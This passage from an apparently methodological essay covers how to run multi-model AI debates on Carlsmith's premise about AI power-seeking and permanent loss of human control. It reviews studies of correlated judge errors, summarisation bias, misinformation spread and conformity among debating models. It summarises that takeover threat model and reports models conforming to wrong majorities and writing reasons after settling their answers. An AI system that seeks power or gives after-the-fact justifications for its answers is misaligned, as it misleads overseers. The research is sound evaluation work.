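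That later paper, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), does measure ρ. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors, ρ, was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, the six models in the utopia session would be equivalent to about two. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

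Choosing models from different developers hardly helped. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the answer key was the majority opinion. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent voices, and on a separate test with more clear-cut answers it was equivalent to 1.99.

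*SynthAVE* (2026) found a larger benefit from mixing model families. Its 21 judge configurations checked labels for products sold online, and their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, three debaters from one family would be worth 1.5 independent voices, and three from different families would be worth 1.8. Mixing is probably worth doing if it costs nothing extra, but on either study's figures a mixed panel of three is still worth fewer than two independent voices. None of these judges had read one another's answers. Debaters do, which makes their answers even less independent.

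Better models may not solve the problem. On both leaderboards, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when wrong, even after accounting for developer and size. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, although 15 guesses at a multiple-choice question would often include it. A majority vote can discard a correct minority answer, which is a good reason to publish every debater's first answer.

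### Similar ideas on open questions

The studies above used questions with fixed options. In a debate, models also have to come up with arguments, and there too they tend to produce the same ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river. The researchers converted the answers to numerical vectors and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Within one model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

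Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that two answers to the same prompt share a topic and format, which raises their similarity score even if the ideas differ. They found that 20 to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas also had similarity scores above 0.8. The original pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. No one had measured how similar people's answers to the same prompts would be.

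Both teams found that answers clustered heavily around one idea. In the newer study, 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 models included the river. The answers also contained 36 other comparisons, 26 of which appeared only in replies that offered several metaphors. This suggests asking each debater in a debate on premise 5 to list distinct arguments before it commits to one. Otherwise, three debaters from three developers may all open with the same point.

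### A forecasting test of mixed panels

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) reports the experiment most relevant to debates on speculative questions, because the models couldn't have learned the outcomes in training. It used 202 yes/no questions, all since resolved, from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Three models forecast each question separately, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. The panel's answer was the median of the three.

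The study compared panels of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with panels of three copies of one of those models. Gemini condensed comments from Metaculus into three short pieces of background information, and the debaters received either all three pieces or one each, making four conditions in total. The study scored forecasts by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better.

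| Panel | Information | Before exchange | After exchange | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Mixed | One piece each | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Same-model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Same-model | One piece each | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

After the exchange, the log loss of mixed panels fell by about 4%, from 0.501 to 0.481, while same-model panels did not improve. The improvement is small, equivalent to always giving the true outcome a probability of 61.8% instead of 60.6%.

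The effect is also uncertain. Schneider and Schramm ran four main tests without adjusting for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by four, giving 0.0125, and their best result does not meet that stricter threshold. With 202 questions, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.023 in that condition, which is slightly larger than the effect it found. The researchers also did not directly test whether mixed panels gained more than same-model panels. Most of the decline in the same-model panels came from copies of Gemini, while copies of Claude improved slightly. Each of those groups covered only about 67 questions.

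The "before" column shows that mixed panels were already ahead before any model had read another's forecast, by 0.024 with shared information and 0.042 with divided information. At face value, mixing the models helped at least as much as discussion did. The background information made no measurable difference to the first forecasts, so this experiment can't settle whether [dividing evidence among debaters](#) is useful.

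### Strong debaters and different debaters

A mixed panel can also do worse than copies of one model if it includes weak members. Wu, Li and Li (2025) studied this in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, using logic puzzles in which each character is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies, or a spy who may do either. They sorted models by solo performance, built six panels, and changed one feature of the debate at a time.

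The strength of the panel's members mattered most. Across debates, a panel whose first answers were 10 points more accurate ended about 6 points more accurate. The order of discussion, a second pass and visible confidence scores had no clear effect. A mixed panel of strong models did slightly better than three copies of one strong model, which the researchers credit to diversity. But the mixed panel contained two models that the other panel lacked, and the individual ability of those two may explain some of the gain.

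Panels without a clear initial majority also did better, by about 8.5 points after adjusting for other factors. Stronger debaters were much more likely to recover after starting in a wrong majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer 34% of the time, and the weaker Flash-Lite as little as 4%.

Ferreira and colleagues found the same order of importance in 80 mixed panels of three small models. Panels of strong models averaged 93.7%, panels of middling ones 87.0% and panels of weak ones 75.6%. Mixing helped the debaters correct one another, with mixed panels overturning 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for same-model panels. But the mixed panels' debates scored about one point below a simple vote among nine independent answers from the same models, so the benefit of a varied panel was available without debate.

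### When to use each arrangement

A debate that one model writes as a single text is enough for a first list of arguments or for checking whether a question is ambiguous. On premise 5, for example, it may quickly show that two speakers mean different things by "permanently". Its verdict should count as one model's answer, however many speakers it includes.

Using one model in separate roles is the natural choice for rehearsal, and it also suits debates meant to present the best case for each side. Because the same model argues both positions, neither side wins merely by having the stronger debater. The verdict is less useful, since the model's own leaning can affect both the arguments and the concessions.

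Copies of one model without roles are useful for measuring how much its answer varies by chance, and as a comparison for a mixed panel. They are a poor way to get a second opinion, because if nine of ten copies reject premise 5, that mostly shows how consistently this model rejects it.

A mixed panel is best for anyone who intends to use the verdict as evidence. Two or three strong models of similar ability are a sensible start, and the organiser shouldn't add a weak model just to include another developer. Before the debate, the same models should answer resolved questions of a similar kind so that the organiser can estimate ρ. Kohli's estimate settled after about 200 items. If ρ is 0.6, three votes against premise 5 should count as about 1.4 independent opinions.

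## Giving the debaters summaries or full texts

After choosing the panel, the organiser has to decide what the debaters will read. A debate on premise 5 could draw on Carlsmith's report, which runs to dozens of pages, on the essays of a critic whom one debater represents, and on everything the debaters wrote in earlier rounds. The organiser can replace any of these with a summary to save money or to fit the context window.

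No study has compared summaries with full texts in debates on speculative questions. The closest evidence comes from work on summaries of scientific papers, simulations of survey respondents, and debates about mathematics and fact-checking, and the results are mixed.

### Source documents

The main danger in summarising a source is broadening its claims. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category instead of a stated number or group, used the present tense, or recommended an action. One trial, for example, found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3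 turned this into a claim that the drug is "an effective and safe treatment option", leaving out the dose and the 26 weeks.

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries out of 100 contained one.

| Model that wrote the summaries | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
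| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the study, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the instruction. Reducing the temperature from 0.7 to 0, which makes a model's choice of tokens less random, lowered the odds by 76%. For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with medical experts who had summarised the same papers for a journal digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries.

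These counts overstate how often a summary would mislead a debater. A change from "did not increase" to "does not increase" was enough to count, and the researchers did not check whether the evidence justified the broader wording. The models also date from early 2025 or before, but the newer ones generally did worse than the older ones, so there is little reason to assume that later models have solved the problem.

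A summary can also be accurate and still leave out what a debate needs. A short summary of Carlsmith's report might read:

> Carlsmith argues that by 2070 AI systems could seek power and escape human control. He breaks the argument into six premises and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 5%.

Both sentences are true. Yet a debater who has only this paragraph has no basis for several of the most useful objections.

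| Missing from the summary | Objection that depends on it |
|---|---|
| The probability of each premise | Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 is too high, even if his other figures are right |
| The rule that each probability assumes the earlier premises | An estimate for premise 5 that ignores the trillion-dollar disaster answers a different question |
| The $1 trillion threshold in premise 4 | Damage on that scale would make governments act while they still could |
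| The separate premise that losing power is an existential catastrophe | Humanity could lose power and keep much of its long-term potential |
| The range of results, from about 1% to about 40% | The figure of 5% looks more precise than it is |
| The point that the product is a lower bound | The total leaves out catastrophes in which one of the premises is false |

A debater might supply some of this from memory, because the training data of current models probably include the report or discussions of it. The other debaters, who have only the summary, then have no way to check. For example, a debater might recall Carlsmith's estimate as "more than 10%", which is his later view rather than the figure in the original report.

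A careless summary of the premises could also turn a limited claim into a general one, the kind of change that Peters and Chin-Yee saw most often. Carlsmith's premise 4 concerns *some* deployed systems. Shortening it to "AI systems seek power" makes it a claim about AI in general, which is easier to attack and which Carlsmith doesn't make.

Usually every debater gets the same summary, so they all share its gaps. If the summary leaves out the reasons Carlsmith's report gives to expect a permanent loss of control, three debaters might agree that he gives none. Their agreement would be very weak evidence of what the report says, even if the debaters were different models.

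### The writings of a simulated person

Summaries do better when a debater speaks for a real person, at least by one measure. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI to interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, then had a model answer survey questions as each person would. The interview transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.

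People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later. The first version of the study divided the model's accuracy by the participants' consistency. A score of 1 would mean the model matched a person's answers as well as that person matched their own two weeks later.

| What the model read about the person | Score |
|---|---|
| Full interview transcript | 0.85 |
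| Bullet-point summary of the interview | 0.83 |
| Transcript with 80% removed | 0.79 |
| A paragraph the person had written about themselves | 0.70 |

Summarising the interview lowered the score by only 0.02, less than cutting the transcript to a fifth of its length did. The short self-written paragraph did much worse. A later version of the study, which used Claude Opus 5.5, suggests why. Before any adjustment for consistency, the model was right 69.4% of the time with the interview and 59.7% with the self-written paragraph. Always choosing the most common answer in the sample would have been right 59.3% of the time, so the paragraph gave the model almost no useful information about the individual.

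This is evidence against introducing each debater in only a few lines. It moderately supports using detailed summaries, but predicting survey answers is easier than predicting arguments. A list of Carlsmith's positions could help a model answer a questionnaire as he would, yet omit his reply to the multiple-stage fallacy, which a model debating as him would need.

Even a lot of material doesn't make a simulation reliable in every respect. Park and colleagues found that adding interviews and survey answers to the prompt did not improve predictions of people's choices in economic games with real money. It therefore makes sense to give a model standing in for a real person the full text of that person's writing on the disputed premise, and to summarise only the background. If t1mchee's simulated Cambridge speakers had worked from short biographies instead of papers and interviews, they would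 probably have argued like generic holders of their positions.

### The record of earlier rounds

A debate produces its own reading matter, and the amount grows quickly. Suppose that n debaters each write L tokens per round and that everyone reads everything written so far. Before round r, the record contains n(r − 1)L tokens. All n debaters read it, so that round requires n²(r − 1)L tokens of reading. Over R rounds, the total is

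n²L × R(R − 1) / 2.

With three debaters and five rounds, this comes to 90L, or 90,000 tokens if each reply has 1,000. Doubling the number of debaters would quadruple it.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*, derive this formula and test ways to reduce the number of tokens the debaters read. They ran debates of this size with four small open models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. In one version the debaters read the transcript, and in another a summary replaced it after each round. The summaries cut the reading by about 70%, from 59,000–79,000 tokens per question to 18,000–23,000.

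Debates with summaries were also more accurate in all twelve combinations of model and question set. The gains ranged from 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points and averaged 1.3. Each gain is small; on the 448 science questions, 1.2 points is about five more correct answers. But the gains were consistent, which suggests that a longer record can lower accuracy.

The researchers attribute this to the repetition and abandoned lines of reasoning that fill the transcripts. But the summaries may also have had an advantage because some transcripts were incomplete. By the fifth round, the transcripts of at least some debates no longer fitted in the context window, so the researchers cut them short. Ferreira and colleagues had to rerun debates that overflowed in a similar way.

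The same researchers also converted the transcript into an image for the models to read. This cut the input to under 5,000 tokens and worked better than the summaries in eleven of the twelve combinations. An image keeps all the arguments, at least in principle, so the problem with long transcripts may be the number of tokens rather than the amount of content.

Du and colleagues similarly found that condensing the other debaters' answers into one text worked better than pasting them all into the prompt. They also noticed that in long debates the models relied mostly on the latest messages. They used a 2023 ChatGPT model, and current models may use long inputs better.

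*GroupDebate* (2024) describes a compromise in which debaters read one another's full replies within small groups, and only summaries pass between groups. This saved up to 51.7% of the tokens and improved accuracy on several tests. But the ordinary debates in the comparison also used summaries, so the experiment doesn't show whether full transcripts would have done better than either method.

Hiding the record of the previous round from the debaters altogether seems to be a mistake. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, acting as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, decide whether a text supported a claim. On a set of claims from Wikipedia, the panel scored 0.836 when the debaters saw the full record and 0.788 when they saw none of it. This doesn't count against summaries, because Ji compared the full record with no record at all.

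Ji's other measurements show how much a summary could safely remove. A program scored how much new content each second-round argument added to the first round, with 0 meaning none. The median was 0.068, so a typical reply mostly repeated the first round. About one in twenty scored above 0.347. A good summary would have to drop most of the text and keep those few new points, but novelty alone is a poor guide to which ones matter. In a sample of 3,000 replies, those with more new material were slightly less likely to be correct.

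The results from mathematics may not carry over to speculative questions. A debater who loses a step in a calculation can usually work it out again. But suppose a debater on premise 5 writes that governments would regain control *if the AI systems depend on a few large data centres*. If the summary keeps only "governments would regain control", the next speaker won't see the condition, which is the part most worth attacking. Until someone tests this, I expect summaries of earlier rounds to do more harm in debates on speculative questions than in debates on mathematics.

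### Dividing the reading among the debaters

Debaters can be given different material to read. Schneider and Schramm found no measurable benefit from dividing three short pieces of background among their debaters, but a larger experiment gives some reason to try it. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested a method called InfoDelphi on 375 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each question came with up to 30 search results, with a title, link and text snippet for each. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini all received the most relevant half, and the software divided the rest among them so that each copy also had evidence of its own. The copies made forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again.

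The argument for this design uses the correlation between debaters' errors, ρ, from the formula for independent voices. Let s be the share of the evidence that everyone reads. Li and colleagues treat each debater's error as s times a shared error plus (1 − s) times a private one. If both kinds of error have the same variance and are all independent of one another, then

ρ = s² / [s² + (1 − s)²].

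If three debaters all read every text, the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 1, and they provide only as much evidence as one independent debater. They are equivalent to 1.5 independent debaters if they share half their reading, which makes ρ 0.5. That second figure is too high for copies of one model, which also share errors unrelated to the reading.

Li and colleagues scored forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. InfoDelphi scored 0.178, which they report as an improvement of 12 to 18% over the strongest alternatives. The 12% is relative to an ordinary debate with the same evidence for everyone, which scored 0.202. The 18% is relative to a single model reasoning step by step, which scored 0.216. A single model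 with a plain prompt did better, at 0.201, which reduces the gain over single models to 11%.

The researchers then changed one feature at a time.

| Version | Brier score | Correct side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard InfoDelphi | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| Evidence dealt out at random | 0.188 | 76.2% |
| 30% of the evidence shared | 0.191 | 75.5% |
| All the evidence shared | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| Equal weight for every forecast | 0.196 | 74.9% |
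| A third round | 0.196 | 75.7% |
| No exchange | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Exchange of forecasts without reasons | 0.211 | 70.4% |

Most of these differences may be noise. When Li and colleagues ran the standard version three times, the same model averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009. That is close to the 0.193 for sharing all the evidence, so it is uncertain whether dividing the evidence helps. Only the last two rows are far from that average. Exchanging reasons helped, but exchanging forecasts alone was no better than exchanging nothing.

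Debaters need to know the reasons behind each other's forecasts to tell whether they have two pieces of evidence or one. Suppose two debaters start at 50% on some claim, and each then reads a report that is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each debater's odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, or a probability of 80%. If the reports are independent, anyone who knew both should reach odds of 16:1, or 94%. If both debaters read the same news story, the answer should stay at 80%. Each debater forecasts 80% in either case, so the forecasts alone aren't enough to choose between the two answers.

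In a debate on premise 5, all the debaters need the wording of the premise, the definitions and the assumption about the trillion-dollar disaster. One debater could also receive the superforecasters' figures, another Soares's criticism of Carlsmith, and a third records of how governments have responded to past disasters. Each would then have information to share with the others. But InfoDelphi's debaters had only snippets, so the experiment doesn't provide evidence about dividing long documents among debaters.

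### What one misinformed debater does

The drawback of private evidence is that the other debaters can't check it. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied panels in which some debaters had read a false passage but none was trying to deceive. They tested three open models on questions about common sense, general knowledge and moral judgement. A relevant false passage lowered a single model's accuracy by 0.12 to 0.43, whereas irrelevant text usually made little difference.

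The researchers then gave the passage to one, two or all three members of a panel. For comparison, they had the same model answer three separate times, showing it the passage in the same number of runs, and took a majority vote. This comparison matters because two well-informed debaters can outvote a misinformed one without any discussion.

With one misinformed debater, discussion was never significantly better than the vote. On the moral questions it was worse for all three models, by 0.07 to 0.12 when the debate ended in a vote. The misinformed debater was no more persuasive than anyone else who disagreed, but it disagreed more often. Others adopted its answer in 24 to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that the last position helps correct answers too, so speaking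 last gives a debater more influence whether it is right or wrong.

When two or three debaters had read the false passage, discussion raised accuracy by up to 0.24 over the vote, which was still far from a full recovery. Panels in which everyone had read the passage scored 0.16 to 0.45 below a single model that hadn't. Giving the whole panel a faulty summary creates the same situation, though usually a milder one, because Becker and colleagues used passages that two other models had confirmed as misleading.

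True information can also spread from one debater to the others. On the common-sense questions, giving a helpful passage to one debater produced 48 to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one debater produced only 25 to 28% of the harm of giving it to all three. The gap was smaller on general knowledge, and one model showed none, but the result offers some reassurance to anyone who wants to divide the reading among the debaters.

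The simplest protection was a sentence in the prompt warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three debaters had the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 0.18 in debates that ended in a vote. It did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. Adding a model that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never helped.

### Preparing the reading and testing its effect

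The organiser can start by counting the tokens the debaters will read. If n debaters reread a source of S tokens in each of R rounds, they read nRS tokens of source text. For three debaters, three rounds and a 50,000-token report, that is 450,000 tokens. If each reply has 1,000 tokens, rereading the earlier replies adds only 27,000, so summarising the transcript saves relatively few tokens when the source is long. In the last round, each debater's context window must have room for the report, 6,000 tokens of earlier replies, its own working and its answer.

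Debaters should get the full source if it fits in their context window. Otherwise, excerpts are safer than a summary because they keep the author's words. For a debate on premise 5, the excerpts should include Carlsmith's discussion of the premise, his definitions, and the list of all six premises with their probabilities. A summary can cover the rest, but someone should check its numbers, conditions, dates and words such as "some" against the original, since asking the model to be accurate may not be enough.

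Quotations are easier to check if the organiser numbers the paragraphs of every source. The prompt can require each debater to quote the exact words it relies on and give the paragraph number. A simple program can then search the sources for each quotation and flag any that don't appear. A match proves only that the words are in the source, so a person still has to read the full paragraph for each important quotation. The sources should stay available after the debate. Judges need them to verify quotations, and whoever writes the synthesis needs them because qualifications can be lost again at that stage.

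The remaining step is to run perhaps ten debates with full texts and ten with summaries, keeping the panel, question, speaking order and number of rounds the same. Each debater should give a probability before and after the discussion. If the first estimates differ between the full-text and summary debates, the difference must come from the reading or from chance, because the discussion has not yet begun.

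If the full-text debates on premise 5 end between 5 and 12% and the summary debates end between 18 and 30%, the summary has changed the verdict, and the next step is to find the missing passage that explains the gap. If the two ranges largely overlap, the summary is probably good enough for this panel and question. Comparing the arguments is still useful, because an objection that appears in eight full-text debates and no summary debates may matter more than a small shift in the average. Repeating the test with another model's summary would show whether the loss comes from shortening the text or from what the first model kept.

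## Running the exchange: rounds, order and tone

The way the software passes replies between debaters matters because debaters can change their answers for reasons that have little to do with the arguments. The best-documented reason is conformity, which means adopting an answer because another debater stated it, whether or not it is better. A good procedure limits conformity and keeps a record that lets readers detect it.

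### A basic procedure

Suppose three models are to debate Carlsmith's premise 5, that humanity permanently loses power after a trillion-dollar AI disaster. One workable procedure is:

1. Before the first call, write down the model versions, temperature, prompts, number of rounds and rule for combining the final answers.
2. Ask each debater for a private first answer in a fresh session. It should give a probability, its main reasons, and the evidence that would change its mind.
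3. Send every debater the others' answers at the same time, under neutral labels such as "Debater A". Include its own previous answer, marked as its own.
4. Ask each debater to reply to the strongest argument against its view and then give an updated probability on a private ballot. Pass on the reply but not the ballot.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 once, using the new replies, and then stop, whether or not the debaters agree.
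6. As a control, return each first answer to the model that wrote it and ask it to reconsider for the same number of rounds, without the others' replies. This is the reflection baseline.

The debate takes nine calls, three for the first answers and six for the two rounds of exchange. The control reuses the first answers and needs six more, so ten repetitions take 150 calls.

Having debaters answer privately before the exchange improved scores slightly in one study. In *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), debaters normally spoke in turn, so later speakers could read an answer before producing their own. When every debater drafted a solution first, scores rose by up to 3.3%. The study tested this with copies of Llama 3, an older model, on questions with known answers. The organiser needs first answers anyway, to measure any change of position.

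Becker and colleagues found that the last speaker has an advantage. Having the debaters reply at the same time removes it. If they have to take turns, as in a rehearsal for a real event, the organiser can rotate the order so that each speaks last equally often.

### Friendly and hostile debates

Many prompts tell debaters either to be constructive or to attack. Qian tested the effects of such instructions using 50 questions from international opinion surveys, none with a right answer. One was whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl.

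The same-model panel consisted of three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The same-family panel combined Terra with two other GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Sol, and the mixed panel combined Terra with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. The debaters argued in pairs for four replies or in threes for five. For each reply, the software assigned a friendly tone instruction (seek common ground and concede readily), a hostile one (stress-test every position, including your own), or none. The debater then rated its agreement with the message it was answering and chose an option on the original question. The other debaters saw only the reply.

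| Panel | Strong agreement, friendly | No tone instruction | Hostile | Final option same as first, all tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two debaters, same model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 94.6% |
| Two debaters, same family | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 92.2% |
| Two debaters, mixed | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 94.5% |
| Three debaters, same model | 96.3% | 92.4% | 14.0% | 95.8% |
| Three debaters, same family | 83.6% | 76.3% | 15.2% | 96.3% |
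| Three debaters, mixed | 70.7% | 64.7% | 9.5% | 96.6% |

The tone instruction strongly affected how much agreement the debaters expressed, but they rarely changed their answers. The debaters rated their own agreement, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rated a sample of replies without seeing those ratings or the instructions, gave the same rating in 82 to 92% of cases. Even with no tone instruction, the debaters strongly agreed with the message they were answering in most replies. They strongly disagreed in only 9 of the 7,797 replies in the whole study.

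Qian also tried forcing disagreement in 300 cases with mixed pairs, by privately instructing one debater to oppose the message it was answering. The other debater then leaned towards disagreement in 76.0% of its replies, compared with 25.7% without the instruction. But it changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

The forced arguments did have some effect on how strongly models endorsed their own earlier statements, which Qian measured for two of them on a scale from 1 to 7. Qwen's rating was 5.54 after a forced argument, compared with 6.76 after neutral filler text. Inkling's was 6.79, compared with 6.99. A debater can therefore become less sure of its position without choosing a different option, which is a good reason to ask for probabilities on the ballot.

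Debaters who changed their option had usually conceded a point first. When one debater pushed back and the other then strongly agreed, the one that agreed switched every time in the two OpenAI panels and 55% of the time in the mixed one, though each figure comes from 20 cases or fewer. In one of these cases, Terra had called homosexuality "not a moral issue" but switched to "morally acceptable" after Inkling argued that the first answer could seem to evade the survey's question. Terra reinterpreted the options but hardly changed its ethical view, so a clearer question might have prevented the switch.

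For a debate on premise 5, it makes sense to leave out the tone instruction when estimating a probability, and to run some extra hostile debates to collect objections. The organiser should publish any tone instruction, because a reader who sees three debaters agreeing warmly needs to know whether the prompt asked for it.

### How other debaters' answers take effect

Qian's debaters mostly kept their positions. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found that three small open models, with roughly 8 to 10 billion weights each, changed position much more. Their 2,400 questions covered knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety, and 1,700 of them had a reference answer. Three copies of one model answered separately, then read one another's full responses and answered again for three rounds. The reflection baseline ran for the same number of rounds.

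To find out when a debater settles on an answer, the researchers took replies in which a debater had changed its answer, deleted the written reasoning, and made the model choose at once. If the model picked the answer that the deleted reasoning had supported, its choice was settled before it wrote any reasons.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answers already settled, debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
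| Changed answers already settled, reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |
| Effect on odds of a strong track record instead of a poor one | ×1.8 | ×2.4 | ×6.7 |
| Effect on odds of "professor" instead of "member of the public" | ×1.1 | ×1.0 | ×2.2 |
| Effect on odds of labelling a text as the debater's own | ×2.1 | ×3.0 | ×3.7 |
| Rise in unanimous wrong answers, debate over reflection | 3.1 points | 7.4 points | 3.6 points |

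In about two thirds of the cases where Qwen changed its answer during debate, the new answer was settled as soon as it had read the other replies, so the explanation it wrote afterwards can't be a record of how it reached that answer. The change could still be reasonable, because Qwen may have recognised a good argument while reading. When the researchers showed Qwen the reasoning and the stated answers from the other replies separately, the reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined influence.

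An organiser can run a similar check by asking the debater for a quick probability after it reads the others' replies and before it writes its own. With a model that normally reasons before answering, this works only if the organiser can turn the reasoning off.

The odds in the table are the odds that a model adopts another debater's answer rather than keeping its own earlier one. Batra and colleagues reported the effects as changes in log odds, which the table converts to multipliers. For example, if Llama were evenly split between the two answers when the other debater had a poor record, a strong record with the same argument would raise the chance of Llama adopting that debater's answer from 50% to about 71%. Academic status mattered less than track record in all three models, and a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a debater with no description.

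In the labelling test, the researchers swapped the labels on the debater's previous response and another debater's response. All three models gave the same text much more weight when the prompt presented it as their own. Moving that text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. A mistake in the software that assembles the prompts could therefore change the outcome of a debate, so someone should read at least one complete prompt from each round. Leaving out developers' names and descriptions of expertise is also safest. A debater told that its opponent is a famous model may treat the name as evidence of reliability, although the experiment did not test that.

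### Unanimous errors and abandoned answers

Debate made the small models agree more often, including on wrong answers. After three rounds, all three copies of Llama gave the same wrong answer on 19.2% of the questions with a reference answer, compared with 11.8% after reflection. Debate was at most about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers.

When the first answers split two to one and the debate ended unanimously, the debaters settled on the initial majority's answer 73 to 83% of the time. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama panels ended unanimous on that wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43%, respectively, without communication.

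Batra and colleagues also ran 600 of the questions for twelve rounds. When a question had a reference answer and the debaters initially disagreed, three debaters ended up equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voices, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) counted how often debaters gave up correct answers. They built ten panels of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and ran two rounds of debate on common-sense, general-knowledge and arithmetic questions. Overall, debaters changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The worst result was on general knowledge, where the accuracy of a panel of one Llama and two copies of the weaker Mistral fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. The accuracy of a panel of three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model, hardly changed.

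Debaters were most likely to abandon a correct answer when nobody else in the panel shared it. Deferring to a majority is sometimes right, though. Suppose three debaters are each right 70% of the time on yes/no questions, and their errors are independent. When they split two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time, so the lone debater should usually defer. But if the other two always give the same answer, they count as only one opinion, and the chance that they are right falls to 50%. Copies of one model are much closer to this second case, so they have less reason to defer to one another.

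Wynn and colleagues tried to discourage conformity by promising the debaters a payoff for each correct answer. This did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers they abandoned, and in many cases they abandoned more. Telling debaters on premise 5 to care only about the truth is therefore unlikely to stop them from conforming, although newer models may respond better to such instructions.

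### How a slight leaning becomes a consensus

A panel can become unanimous without anyone producing a good argument. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains this with an equation that physicists use for magnets. Each debater's answer counts as +1 for yes or −1 for no, and m(t) is the average in round t. A value of 0 means an even split, and 1 means that everyone says yes. The average in the next round is

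m(t+1) = tanh[β(J·m(t) + h)].

Here J is how strongly the debaters follow one another, h is the leaning each would have on its own, and β is how consistently they act on those influences. β is high when the temperature is low. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1.

For small x, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so each round roughly multiplies a small leaning in the panel by βJ and adds βh. The leaning settles near a small value if βJ is below 1, but grows until the panel is close to unanimous if βJ is above 1. The table starts from m = 0.1, a 55 to 45 split, with βh = 0.05.

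| Round | m when βJ = 1.5 | Share saying yes | m when βJ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 55% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 83% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 89% | 0.10 |

Both groups start with the same split and have the same leaning of their own, and neither has learned anything new. They differ only in how strongly the debaters follow one another.

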